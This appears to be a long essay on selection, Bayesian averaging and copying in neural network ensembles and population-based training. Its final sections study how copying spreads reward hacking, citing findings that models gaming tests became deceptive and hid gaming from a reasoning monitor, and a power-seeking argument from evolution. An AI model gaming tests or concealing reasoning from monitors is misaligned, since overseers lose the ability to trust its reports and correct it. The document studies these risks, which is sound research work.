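A deep ensemble keeps each member's share at 1/M. Under the replicator equation, equal shares stay equal only if every member has the same fitness, which is why the empirical Bayes proof required members with identical likelihoods. Harper notes that when all types are equally fit, any set of shares stays constant, equal or not. If the members' likelihoods differ, an ensemble's shares stay equal only because nobody applies the update.

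### Five variants under selection

Suppose a population contains five variants with equal shares. One has a fitness of 1.2 and the other four have a fitness of 1.0. The average fitness is 1.04, so after one round the fitter variant has a share of 0.2 × 1.2 / 1.04, or about 23%. After t rounds its share is 1.2^t / (1.2^t + 4).

The effective number of variants, which is one over the sum of the squared shares, measures how much variety remains. It is 5 when five variants have equal shares and 1 when a single variant makes up the whole population.

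| Rounds | Share of the fitter variant | Share of each other variant | Effective number | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 5.0 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 38% | 15% | 4.1 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 61% | 10% | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 91% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.18 |

All five variants are still present after 20 rounds, but the population behaves almost as if it had only one. An ensemble of the same five would still have an effective number of 5.

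The average fitness rises because the variants' shares change, even though no variant has improved. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) derives that the increase equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. In the example, the increase is 0.006 in the first round, peaks at 0.009 after seven rounds, when the fitter variant makes up about half of the population, and falls to 0.003 after 20. Selection therefore needs variation in fitness to raise the average and, in this simple case, eventually removes that variation.

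In Bayesian terms, a fitness of 1.2 against 1.0 means that one hypothesis gives each observation a probability 20% higher than its rivals do. These advantages multiply across observations, so over a large dataset even tiny differences in average loss between networks can produce very unequal posterior weights.

### Copying in a finite population

The replicator equation allows a variant to have any share, such as 2.4%. A population of five individuals can't contain 2.4% of a variant, so reproduction has to produce whole copies. The Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in population genetics, describes how this works. Each of the N individuals in the new generation picks a parent at random from the old one, with probability

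P(parent is individual m) = f_m / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

Some individuals leave several copies and others leave none. On average, one round changes the shares exactly as the replicator equation predicts, but the result of any particular round depends on chance.

Statisticians use nearly the same procedure to approximate Bayesian updating. Suppose that they want to follow an aircraft with a noisy radar. A particle filter represents the possible positions by a set of guesses, called particles, and repeats three steps:

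1. Move each particle at random, in the way the aircraft might have moved.
2. Weight each particle by the likelihood of the latest radar reading if the aircraft were there.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The third step, resampling, turns reweighting into copying. Koskela, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Genealogical processes of non-neutral population models under rapid mutation*, describe the correspondence with the Wright–Fisher model. A particle's position corresponds to a genotype, its weight to fitness, and its random movement to mutation. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, also treat the two algorithms as equivalent.

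Chance can easily outweigh a fitness advantage when the population is small. In the example of five variants, with one individual of each, the fitter variant has a 23% chance of being the parent of any given offspring. The chance that all five offspring have other parents, so that the fitter variant disappears in the first round, is 0.77⁵, or 27%.

If the process continues without mutation, a single variant eventually takes over. The fitter variant has about a 37% chance of doing so, compared with 20% if it had no advantage. The replicator equation, which in effect assumes an infinite population, predicts that the fitter variant always takes over. In a population of 1,000 starting with 200 of each variant, it would be practically certain to take over.

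Copying is also harder to reverse than reweighting, because a variant with no surviving copies can return only through mutation. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that has fallen to a tiny share can still recover if later evidence favours it.

### Loss of variety by chance

Copying reduces variety even when all the variants are equally fit. Suppose five individuals each have a different ancestry, and each new individual has a parent chosen at random, with equal probabilities. Variety can be measured by H, the probability that two individuals drawn with replacement have different ancestries. At the start H is 0.80, because the second draw has a one-in-five chance of being the same individual as the first.

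After a round of copying, two draws can differ in ancestry only if they pick different individuals, which has a probability of 4/5. Those two individuals chose their parents independently, so their parents differ in ancestry with the old probability H. The expected value after one round is therefore

new H = (1 − 1/N) × H

With N = 5, each round removes a fifth of the remaining variety on average:

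| Rounds of copying | Five individuals who copy at random | Five independent ensemble members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Biologists call this genetic drift, and it is slower in larger populations. With 100 individuals, H would start at 0.99 and still be about 0.90 after ten rounds. A deep ensemble has no generations, so it undergoes neither selection nor drift. It therefore differs even from a population in which all variants are equally fit, which still loses variety through copying.

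Drift depends on how the copying works. Some particle filters use systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly instead of making them independently. If all the weights are equal, this method copies every particle once and no ancestry disappears. But it can't prevent losses when the weights differ, because extra copies of one particle have to replace others. Koskela and colleagues also found special cases in which independent draws led to fewer shared ancestors than systematic resampling did.

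After many rounds, the particles descend from very few ancestors. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) notes that this makes estimates based on the particles' whole histories unreliable. Random movement keeps the current positions varied, but the particles share most of their past. Koskela and colleagues remark that many advances in particle filters over the past three decades are ways to limit the effects of selection or avoid it.

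They also proved that, with a large population and fast enough mutation, the family tree has the same form as it would without selection, apart from a change in the timescale. Looking back in time, every pair of lineages is equally likely to be the next to meet in a common ancestor, because mutation erases a parent's advantage before the next merger. The assumption of fast mutation is realistic for some particle filters but much less so for organisms, which usually mutate slowly.

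How much a shared past affects copied neural networks depends on when the copies separate, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues showed with late-branching models. Later changes may restore some variety, but counting the distinct networks in a population can overestimate how different they are.

### When no model is correct

Given enough data, we want to concentrate on the best hypothesis if one of them is correct, but if all of them are wrong, the best single model may predict worse than a mixture. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in which the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none is right.

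The model with mean 3 is the closest. Its average log loss is 0.10 lower than that of the model with mean 4, so after 100 observations Bayes' rule typically gives it about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much weight. The Bayesian average is then almost exactly this model's prediction, even though the model is wrong.

The table gives the average log loss of several predictions above the lowest possible, which only the true distribution achieves.

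| Prediction | Excess log loss |
|---|---|
| Model with mean 3 | 0.080 |
| Model with mean 4 | 0.180 |
| Equal average of these two | 0.016 |
| The same two, weighted 60% and 40% | 0.011 |
| Equal average of all eight | 0.68 |

An equal average of the two nearest models has only a fifth of the best model's excess loss. One model's mean is too low and the other's is too high, so their average covers the true distribution better than either alone. But an equal average of all eight models is far worse than the best model, because most of the eight are poor. A fixed average can beat selection when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. Wang and Wang found that members of a deep ensemble often meet this condition on familiar data.

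Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking. It leaves out each observation in turn, fits the models to the rest, and chooses the weights that give the omitted observations the highest probability under the combined prediction. In 500 simulations of the example, stacking predicted better than Bayesian averaging except with very few observations.

Bayes' rule scores each model separately, so a model gains no weight for correcting another's mistakes. Shalizi makes the same point using the relation between pooled loss, average loss and spread, and recommends giving more weight to models that are mostly good but err in different ways, which requires judging each model by what it adds to the others.

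The statistician Edward George, quoted in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), argues that Bayesian averaging can improve on a single selected model even when every model is wrong. Yao and colleagues found the same in a test with 15 incomplete regression models, but the advantage disappeared as the data increased and the weights settled on one model.

The weights can collapse onto a single program after very little data. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write statistical programs to predict losses in US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 250 candidates for each hazard. After 20 observations, the leading program for each hazard had a Bayesian weight of at least 0.998. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, and the effective number of programs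 was between about 1.6 and 1.9.

However, spreading the weight barely changed the predictions. On ten held-out counties, the total log score for hurricanes was −5.983 with Bayesian weights and −5.999 with stacking, and the two methods were equally close on the other tasks. In the hurricane task, stacking predicted about as well even though it gave almost no weight to the program favored under Bayesian weighting. Near-total weight on one model is therefore weak evidence that the alternatives predict worse, although a test on ten counties could easily miss a modest difference.

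Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of duplicate candidates by adding more and more copies of the model with mean 4, using 15 observations. Bayesian averaging gave each copy its own prior weight, so the combined prediction moved towards that model and got worse. Copying a member of an equal average also has the same effect as raising its weight. Stacking avoids the problem because duplicates add nothing new to the mixture.

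### Limits of the analogy

The exact match with Bayes' rule holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, considers this a serious weakness, since mutation is central to evolution. In each round with mutation, selection first changes the shares as before, and mutation then moves part of each type's share to other types.

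Suppose 10% of each variant's offspring mutate in the five-variant example, and each mutant is equally likely to become any of the other four variants. The fitter variant's share then settles at about 52% instead of approaching 100%, and the effective number settles at about 3.1. Iacovacci shows that the change in average fitness is the sum of a selection effect and a mutation effect. Once the shares settle, selection raises average fitness by 0.009 per round and mutation lowers it by the same amount.

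Selection and mutation together still have a Bayesian interpretation. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız (2017) shows that they match Bayesian prediction in a hidden Markov model, where the true state changes at random between observations. The aircraft is an example, because it keeps moving while the radar follows it. Akyıldız concludes that evolution is more like tracking than learning, since old observations often lose their influence exponentially fast. This interpretation suits a changing environment better than a search for the network that best explains a fixed dataset, where the right answer stays the same.

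Fitness can also depend on the rest of the population, as Harper points out, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on the probabilities of its rivals. This makes Bayes' rule a special case of the replicator equation. When fitness does depend on the population, selection need not reduce variety, because being rare can be an advantage. Suppose that predators look for the more common of two forms of prey, so that each form's fitness is 2 minus its share of the population. If one form makes up 80% of the population, its fitness is 1.2 and the other's is 1.8. After one round of selection, the common form's share falls to 73%, and it continues towards 50%, so both forms survive.

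Frank objects that the Bayesian analogy provides "little more than a match of labels" and has added little to the understanding of selection, though he leaves open whether someone could develop it further. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* replies that Frank's own equations already have a Bayesian form, which lets biologists borrow results from statistics and control theory. More recently, Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025), in *From Bayes to Darwin*, built a computational model that started with pairs of units that passed on information without heredity, and selected groups of them for accurate Bayesian inference. Darwinian evolution emerged within the groups, but this doesn't establish that evolution in nature arose this way. The match of labels is enough for comparing ensembles with selection, because the comparison concerns how weights change and not why organisms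 evolve.

Iacovacci also stresses that Bayesian updating is only one of many processes that follow the replicator equation, in which shares grow in proportion to some rate. If an engineer copies networks in proportion to their accuracy, a network with 92% accuracy has a fitness 1.02 times that of one with 90%. Their likelihoods could differ by a far larger factor, and the less accurate network could even have the higher likelihood if the other is confidently wrong on a few examples. Such copying is a form of selection, but the resulting shares would not be posterior probabilities.

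## Training methods that discard, weight or copy networks

In a deep ensemble, a network's score has no effect on its place in the population. In other training methods, the score determines whether a network joins the ensemble, how much its predictions count, or how many later networks inherit from it.

| Method | What a network's score can change | Form of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Nothing | None |
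| Ensemble selection | Whether the ensemble includes the network | Discarding |
| Weighted averaging, such as stacking | The network's weight in the average | Reweighting |
| Evolutionary ensemble search | Whether the ensemble includes the network, and how many new networks inherit its architecture | Discarding and breeding |
| Population-based training | How many networks inherit its trained weights and settings | Discarding and copying |

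Repulsive ensembles belong with deep ensembles in this ordering. Their members repel one another during training, but none is added or removed because of its score.

### Choosing members from a pool

Ensemble selection starts with more networks than the ensemble needs and keeps those that predict best together. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues used it to build ensembles whose members have different architectures. In the simpler of their two methods, they drew 200 or 400 architectures at random and trained a network for each independently. They then built the ensemble one network at a time, always adding the one that gave the ensemble the lowest loss on held-out images.

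This procedure can pass over a good network in favour of a worse one. Suppose the pool contains three networks, which give the true labels of two held-out images these probabilities:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.399 |
| Network B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.428 |
| Network C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.511 |
| A and B pooled | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.413 |
| A and C pooled | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.394 |

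Network A joins first because it has the lowest loss. Network C joins next, although it is the worst of the three, because it does well on the image that A does poorly on.

The resulting ensembles of ten did slightly better than deep ensembles on ordinary images from three datasets. With the better search method for each dataset, the error rate was 9.4% on CIFAR-10, 30.4% on CIFAR-100 and 37.0% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 9.7%, 30.9% and 37.5% for the best deep ensembles. The gain was larger on the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate fell from 41.1% to 37.4%. For that test, Zaidi and colleagues used images with other kinds of distortion to choose both the members of their ensembles and the deep ensemble's architecture. The calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell by up to 40%.

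The search did not always lower the error rate. In a second set of experiments, with 15,625 possible architectures and ensembles of three networks, a deep ensemble of the best architecture had an error rate of 7.2% on CIFAR-10, against 7.6% for the better search method. On CIFAR-100, however, the search reduced the error rate from 26.3% to 23.3%.

Discarding networks accounts for only part of the gain. Zaidi and colleagues also trained 200 networks of a single architecture from different starting weights and selected the best combination. This improved on a plain deep ensemble, but mixed architectures still did better for the same total number of trained networks. Weighting the networks unequally added almost nothing, because the fitted weights were close to uniform. Jordahn and colleagues also got close to uniform weights when they fitted them to the members of deep ensembles.

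### Breeding architectures

The other search method fills the pool by evolution. It starts with a population of random architectures, trains a network for each, and repeats four steps:

1. Select a group of networks that predict well together.
2. Pick one of them at random as the parent and make a small change to its architecture, such as replacing one operation.
3. Train a network with the new architecture and add it to the population.
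4. Remove the oldest network from the population.

The pool keeps every trained network, and the final ensemble comes from it, so a network removed from the population can still join the ensemble, though it can no longer be a parent. Removal depends only on age, so a network's score affects reproduction only through the choice of parents.

A child inherits its parent's architecture but not its trained weights. To test whether children still resemble their parents, Zaidi and colleagues took five architectures, made 20 single-change variants of each and trained them all on CIFAR-10. Predictions and scores both clustered by parent architecture. The method therefore meets Lewontin's conditions, with architectures as the units that vary and reproduce.

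Fitness here depends on the rest of the population. A network that closely resembles one already in the selected group usually adds little to the pooled prediction, so it is less likely to become a parent. Being unusual can be an advantage, as with the two forms of prey in the earlier example.

### Copying trained networks

Population-based training copies the trained weights too. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. Engineers often fix these in advance or try many combinations in separate runs. Population-based training adjusts them while a group of networks trains in parallel. A typical version works as follows:

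1. Start with a population of networks that have random weights and random settings.
2. Train each network by gradient descent for a while.
3. Evaluate each network on the measure that matters, such as points in a game. This need not be the loss that gradient descent lowers.
4. Overwrite each network in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
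6. Go back to step 2. When training ends, keep the best network.

If all the comparisons in a population of 40 happen at once, the bottom eight networks are discarded and each of the top eight gains one copy on average. A network in the top 20% therefore has a fitness of 2, one in the bottom 20% has a fitness of 0, and the rest have a fitness of 1. Fitness depends only on rank, so a network in the top 20% gains the same number of copies on average whether it is slightly or far ahead of the rest.

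The copies also inherit whatever their parent has learned through gradient descent, whereas animals don't pass on learned skills through their genes. Jaderberg and colleagues compare their method to earlier "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the biologist who believed that offspring inherit acquired traits.

They tested the method against the same number of independent networks with randomly chosen settings. The best network's average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance on DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional game levels, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. In English-to-German translation, they compared the method with heavily tuned settings, and the gain was small, from 22.30 to 22.65 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

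Copying worked best when it included both weights and settings. On four DeepMind Lab levels with populations of 20, the average score was 58 without copying, 43 with only settings copied, 55 with only weights copied and 68 with both copied.

Copying lowered the score on two of the four Atari games in a population of ten networks but raised it on all four in a population of 80, including from 6,506 to 9,001 on Ms. Pac-Man. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that a small population may not maintain enough diversity to escape a poor solution.

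They also drew family trees for an Atari run and an image-generation run. In each, all the final networks descended from a single initial network, although several lineages had survived for a long time. The particles in a particle filter lose ancestral diversity in the same way.

### When copying favours quick gains

Copying relies on scores from partway through training, and the network that leads then may not lead at the end. Suppose one network has reached 60% accuracy and would eventually reach 77%, while another, with a lower learning rate, has reached 65% but would never exceed 72%. If the second network overwrites the first at this point, the population loses the network that would have become more accurate.

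In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) found this problem on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate often improves accuracy immediately, but good schedules keep it high for much of training. Population-based training lowered the rate too early and reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

One method divides the population into groups. Networks in one group compete on current accuracy. In the others, a network's fitness depends on how quickly a copy of it improves when trained with the settings of the next group down. This raised accuracy to 76.5%, about the same as a hand-tuned schedule.

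Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, report that over long runs, population-based training can perform worse than independent networks with random settings, and they link this to how often networks are copied. Frequent copying may drive the learning rate down until the networks can only refine the solution they already have. It also fills the population with closely related networks, which can cause failure even when the settings never change.

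In this version, four groups of eight networks copy at different rates, with the fastest group copying 50 times as often as the slowest. A weak network in a fast group can copy both the weights and the settings of a better network in a slower group. Networks in slower groups copy only the weights of those in faster groups, which keeps out settings that favour quick gains. The method improved long-term results on simulated control tasks.

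### Copying language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) directly compared copying language models with training them independently. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful answers more likely. They trained populations of eight models and gave eight independent models the same amount of computing power.

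Xu and colleagues use a stricter rule for copying than the original. A model must be in the bottom quarter and trail the best model by a set margin before another overwrites it. If it trails by less, only its settings change. They chose this rule because the scores are noisy and frequent replacement reduces diversity.

The table shows accuracy on a set of logic puzzles near the end of training. "Best" and "worst" are the models with the highest and lowest scores on separate validation puzzles.

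| | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-tuned initial settings** | | | |
| Independent models | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Copying, with settings fixed | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| **Poor initial settings** | | | |
| Independent models | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Copying, with settings fixed | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Copying and changing settings | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

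With well-tuned settings, copying hardly improved the best model, but it raised the worst by about four percentage points. The gap between best and worst shrank from 5.0 points to 1.1, or to 0.2 when the settings stayed fixed. With poor settings, the independent models improved at first and then got much worse. Copying prevented most of this decline, and changing the settings recovered most of the remaining loss.

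These figures are for models answering individually, so we can't infer from them which eight would make the better ensemble. Lion and colleagues found that image classifiers with a shared, partly trained ancestor gained less from pooling than independent ones. Copied language models could have the same disadvantage despite their higher average accuracy.

Better settings explain only part of the benefit. On a different set of tasks, Xu and colleagues merged the population's final settings into one configuration, using medians for numbers and majority votes for other choices, and trained eight new models with it. These did better than the original independent models but worse than the population with copying. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) similarly suggests that such methods are sometimes better treated as ways to train weights than as ways to find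 settings.

### Reducing the population to one

Population-based training combines learning within networks and selection between them. We can separate the two by imagining a population of one network, in which learning could continue but selection could not.

Training a deep ensemble involves no selection among its members. Reducing the ensemble to one network therefore removes the benefit of averaging, but that network still learns by gradient descent in the same way.

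In population-based training, a single network would still learn, but it would have no better network to copy. The original algorithm changes the training settings only after copying, so they would stay fixed and the procedure would become ordinary training. With two or more networks, gradient descent changes each network, and copying changes which networks make up the population.

In evolutionary ensemble search with a population of one, each child replaces its parent whatever its score. Architectures still descend from one another with changes, but selection does not guide that descent. Selection could affect only which networks in the pool join the final ensemble.

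Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, make the same separation mathematically. They describe a very large population by f, the density of networks with each combination of weights and settings. Its rate of change is

rate of change of f = T(f) + E(f)

T stands for gradient descent with noise, which acts on each network separately. E stands for selection and mutation. When a network is due for replacement, the model picks a parent by the Wright–Fisher rule, with a fitness of e^F for a network whose score is F. A network with a score of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to be the parent as one with a score of 1. If there is only one network, it can only copy itself, so there is no selection, but gradient descent continues. Its settings would still wander, because the model changes them at random after each copy.

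If learning is much faster than copying, the networks settle before selection acts on them. Borghi and colleagues show that the population's settings then follow a form of the replicator equation with mutation, in which a setting's fitness is the average score of the settled networks it produces. If selection is strong enough and there is a single best setting, among other conditions, the population's average setting moves towards the best one. The failures on ImageNet arose under different circumstances, because networks were copied before it was clear how well they would eventually perform.

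### Selection without reproduction

Ensemble selection removes networks but doesn't reproduce them. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection can work this way.

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, argues that selection can occur without reproduction. In an example he borrows from Leigh Van Valen, granite weathers and most of its minerals turn to clay, while the tougher quartz grains survive and end up on beaches. The share of quartz increases although no grain reproduces. Bourrat calls this weak selection.

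Differences in survival alone can change a population's makeup quickly, but the population shrinks as its members die. Suppose two types start in equal numbers, and 90% of one and 50% of the other survive each round. After five rounds, the type with the higher survival rate makes up 95% of the survivors, but only 31% of the original population is left. In Bourrat's simulation of 5,000 individuals that could not reproduce, the population soon died out. Such populations rarely last long enough to accumulate a series of useful mutations. Bourrat argues that reproduction and heredity can themselves arise by mutation in a population of survivors and then spread, making complex adaptations possible.

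In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) separates reproduction from its effects on the population. Reproduction supplies new individuals and preserves the changes that selection has made. He calls the second effect memory. He argues that Darwinian evolution needs both effects but that they don't have to come from parents and offspring.

In his thought experiment, a researcher exposes bacteria that can't reproduce to a poison and records how many of each type survive. The researcher then makes a new batch in the same proportions as the survivors and repeats the procedure. The most resistant type eventually takes over, although no bacterium has a parent.

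Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, builds on both accounts. Minimal selection requires memory and variation that affects fitness. What he calls paradigmatic selection, the kind that can produce adaptations, also requires a process that renews the population. Unlike Charbonneau, Papale accepts that selection can occur in a population that is never renewed.

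In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, Zhang and Li (2025) agree that weak selection doesn't need reproduction, but argue that complex biological adaptations require lines of parents and offspring. They object that the researcher does everything in Charbonneau's example, and compare the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by other people underwater.

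The objection is reasonable if we want to know what the bacteria can do on their own, but weaker if we want to know what the whole procedure can produce. As described, the procedure only sorts the original types. If the researcher also made small changes to the recorded types, improvements could build up over many rounds, but the records would then have their own line of descent.

Zhang and Li also argue that Papale's definition of memory, a similarity between successive states of the population, excludes clear cases of natural selection. Suppose half of a population is black and half is white, and each black individual has three offspring while each white one has one. The black share rises from 50% to 75%, so memory is weak by this definition because the two generations differ so much. This is a flaw, but Papale could probably fix it by requiring the new generation to preserve the effects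 of selection instead of resembling the old one.

Applied to neural networks, the four accounts give the following classification. "Full selection" means the kind that can build up complex adaptations.

| Method | Bourrat | Charbonneau | Papale | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | No selection | No selection | No selection | No selection |
| Ensemble selection | Weak selection | Not Darwinian evolution, because no new members appear | Minimal selection | Weak selection |
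| Evolutionary ensemble search | Full selection of architectures | Full selection of architectures | Full selection of architectures | Full selection of architectures |
| Population-based training | Full selection | Full selection | Full selection | Full selection |

Weighted averaging is harder to classify because it neither removes nor copies networks. It resembles weak selection only if we treat a network's weight as its share of a population.

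Zhang and Li limit their claims to biology, but the last column extends their view to networks. They accept that prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way, have parents and offspring, even though cells manufacture the proteins. A prion counts as a parent because it serves as the template for a new one. In population-based training, the parent's weights play the same role, so a network can also count as a parent even though a program does the copying.

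The accounts would differ more sharply over a method that passed on information from the whole population. Xu and colleagues came close to this when they trained eight models with merged settings, which were inherited from the entire population and not from individual parents. Charbonneau and Papale could count the merged settings as a limited form of memory, whereas Zhang and Li would find no lineage. Merging also removed the variation in settings that further selection would need. The new models did worse than the population with copying, as we might expect if lineages matter, but their settings also stayed fixed throughout training, which may explain some of the difference.

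## Which traits spread when successful networks are copied

Copying a network copies all its weights, so the copy inherits everything the original does, including habits that the engineers never meant to reward. Copying makes a trait more common under three conditions:

1. Members of the population differ in the trait.
2. Copies keep the trait.
3. The trait raises the score that decides which members engineers copy.

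These are Lewontin's conditions applied to a single trait. The second may hold only partly, because networks usually keep training after they are copied. Suppose networks with the trait leave 10% more copies than the others, but a fraction u of them lose it before the next round. While the trait is rare, it spreads only if 1.1 × (1 − u) is greater than 1, that is, if u is below about 9%.

The third condition is slightly too strict. A trait with no effect on the score also spreads if the networks that have it score well for another reason. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Sexual reproduction limits it by shuffling genes, which can separate a useless gene from a useful one nearby. Copying a network, however, copies all its weights together.

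### What the score rewards

Gaming an evaluation, or reward hacking, means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A coding model might recognise the test inputs and output the expected answers without solving the problem. If only some networks do this, and the score can't be used to detect it, all three conditions hold.

Other traits help a network get copied without serving its task. A short-lived lead is enough, as with the networks in population-based training that lowered their learning rate too early. Harming rivals can also work. Davis (2024) mentions in *The Standard Analogy* that selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced more aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Suppose six hens each lay six eggs a week. If one becomes a bully that lays only five but drives each of the others down to four, she is the best layer in the coop,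 even though the total has fallen from 36 eggs to 25. Networks could gain copies this way if they compete in a shared game, but not if they are tested separately.

Copying can also spread honesty, if the score rewards it. Suppose two networks can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. If the score is the number of right answers, the guessing network leads by 70 to 60, and copying spreads guessing. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, the guessing network's 30 mistakes reduce its score to 40, and copying spreads the honest network instead.

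A third network that admits ignorance only on questions that look like test questions would also score 60. Under the replicator equation, its share and the honest network's share grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the related point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Selection on a score can make honest test answers common, but the proportion of those networks that are honest elsewhere depends on how often training initially produced each kind.

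### A variant that games the test

Suppose one training run in 100 produces a network that games the test, and that gaming raises its fitness by 10% in every round of copying. After t rounds, the share of gaming networks is 1.1^t / (1.1^t + 99). The table compares this with a test that detects gaming and lowers a gaming network's fitness by 10%, and with independent runs.

| Rounds | Gaming raises fitness by 10% | Gaming lowers fitness by 10% | Independent runs |
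|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.35% | 1% |
| 25 | 9.9% | 0.07% | 1% |
| 50 | 54% | 0.005% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | Less than 0.0001% | 1% |

The share grows slowly at first. The first round adds 0.1 percentage points, while a round near the halfway mark adds 2.4. An engineer who checked a few networks after ten rounds would probably find nothing wrong.

The share of gaming networks among independent runs stays at 1% on average, because no run affects another. A deep ensemble of five contains at least one gaming network with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. For five networks drawn at random from the copied population after 50 rounds, the probability would be 98%.

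Replacing the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, as in population-based training, can spread gaming much faster. If gaming reliably puts a network in the top 20%, the share of gaming networks in a large population doubles each round until it passes 20%, and exceeds half after six rounds.

Chance matters more in small populations. If one of 100 networks games the test, and the parent of each new network is chosen by the Wright–Fisher rule, the gaming variant dies out by chance more than 80% of the time, despite its advantage. Otherwise, it eventually spreads to every network.

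The column for a test that catches gaming shows that selection can help, and it helps more when gaming is common. If half of all runs produced gaming networks and gaming lowered fitness by 10%, 50 rounds of copying would cut their share to 0.5%. In a deep ensemble, their share would stay at half on average, however clearly the test identified them.

### Pressure between networks and within them

The example assumes that only one run in 100 produces a gaming network. That may be far too low, because gradient descent can reinforce gaming within every network, and training the members independently removes only the selection pressure between them. If a flaw in the test is easy enough to find that 90% of runs exploit it, an ensemble of five will have 4.5 gaming members on average, and all five will game the test 59% of the time.

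The Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary biology, separates the two pressures. Let z be the share of tasks on which a network games the test, and f its fitness. From one round to the next,

change in average z = covariance of f and z / average f + average change in z within networks

where the last average counts each network in proportion to the copies it leaves. Suppose that three networks never game the test and a fourth does so on 40% of tasks, for an average of 10%. If the fourth has a fitness of 1.4 and the others 1.0, copying raises the average to 12.7%. If further training then adds five percentage points to every network's rate, the average reaches 17.7%. In a deep ensemble the covariance is zero, because all the members have the same fitness, but training still raises the average from 10% to 15%.

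Copying can't change the average rate of gaming if all four networks game the test equally often, whereas gradient descent can change a population of identical networks, or a single one. However, reinforcement learning can reward a trick only after the model has used it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that as models learned to game their tests during reinforcement learning, they became worse on every measure of misalignment at once. For instance, they gave more deceptive answers and were more willing to take harmful actions when working as agents. The increase began at about the time successful gaming passed 2% of attempts. This resembles hitchhiking because rewarding one trait brought others with it, but it happened through generalisation within a model and needed no copying between models.

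Penalising a model for gaming its tests during training can teach it to hide the gaming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to detect gaming. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept gaming the tests but wrote reasoning that hid it. Selection between networks has the same weakness, because a score that penalises only visible gaming favours hidden gaming over visible gaming.

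A flawed test can also distort the choice of training recipe. If an engineer chooses a learning rate by comparing results on such a test, the chosen rate may produce networks that game the test unusually often. Training the ensemble's members independently doesn't undo that choice.

Gradient descent does not select between members of an ensemble, though some writers count it as a form of selection. *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes, lists gradient descent on Atari games beside bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects none of them. Another replied that it in effect chooses among all the small steps a network could take, according to how much each would lower the loss. This reply describes the pressure within a network fairly well, but the steps not taken never existed as networks.

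### Arguments from evolution

Arguments about AI risk often compare training with evolution. Some of these arguments depend on differential reproduction, while others would apply just as well to a single network.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and later systems retain and copy features of earlier ones. Since natural selection tends to favour organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources, Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish and power-seeking AI systems too.

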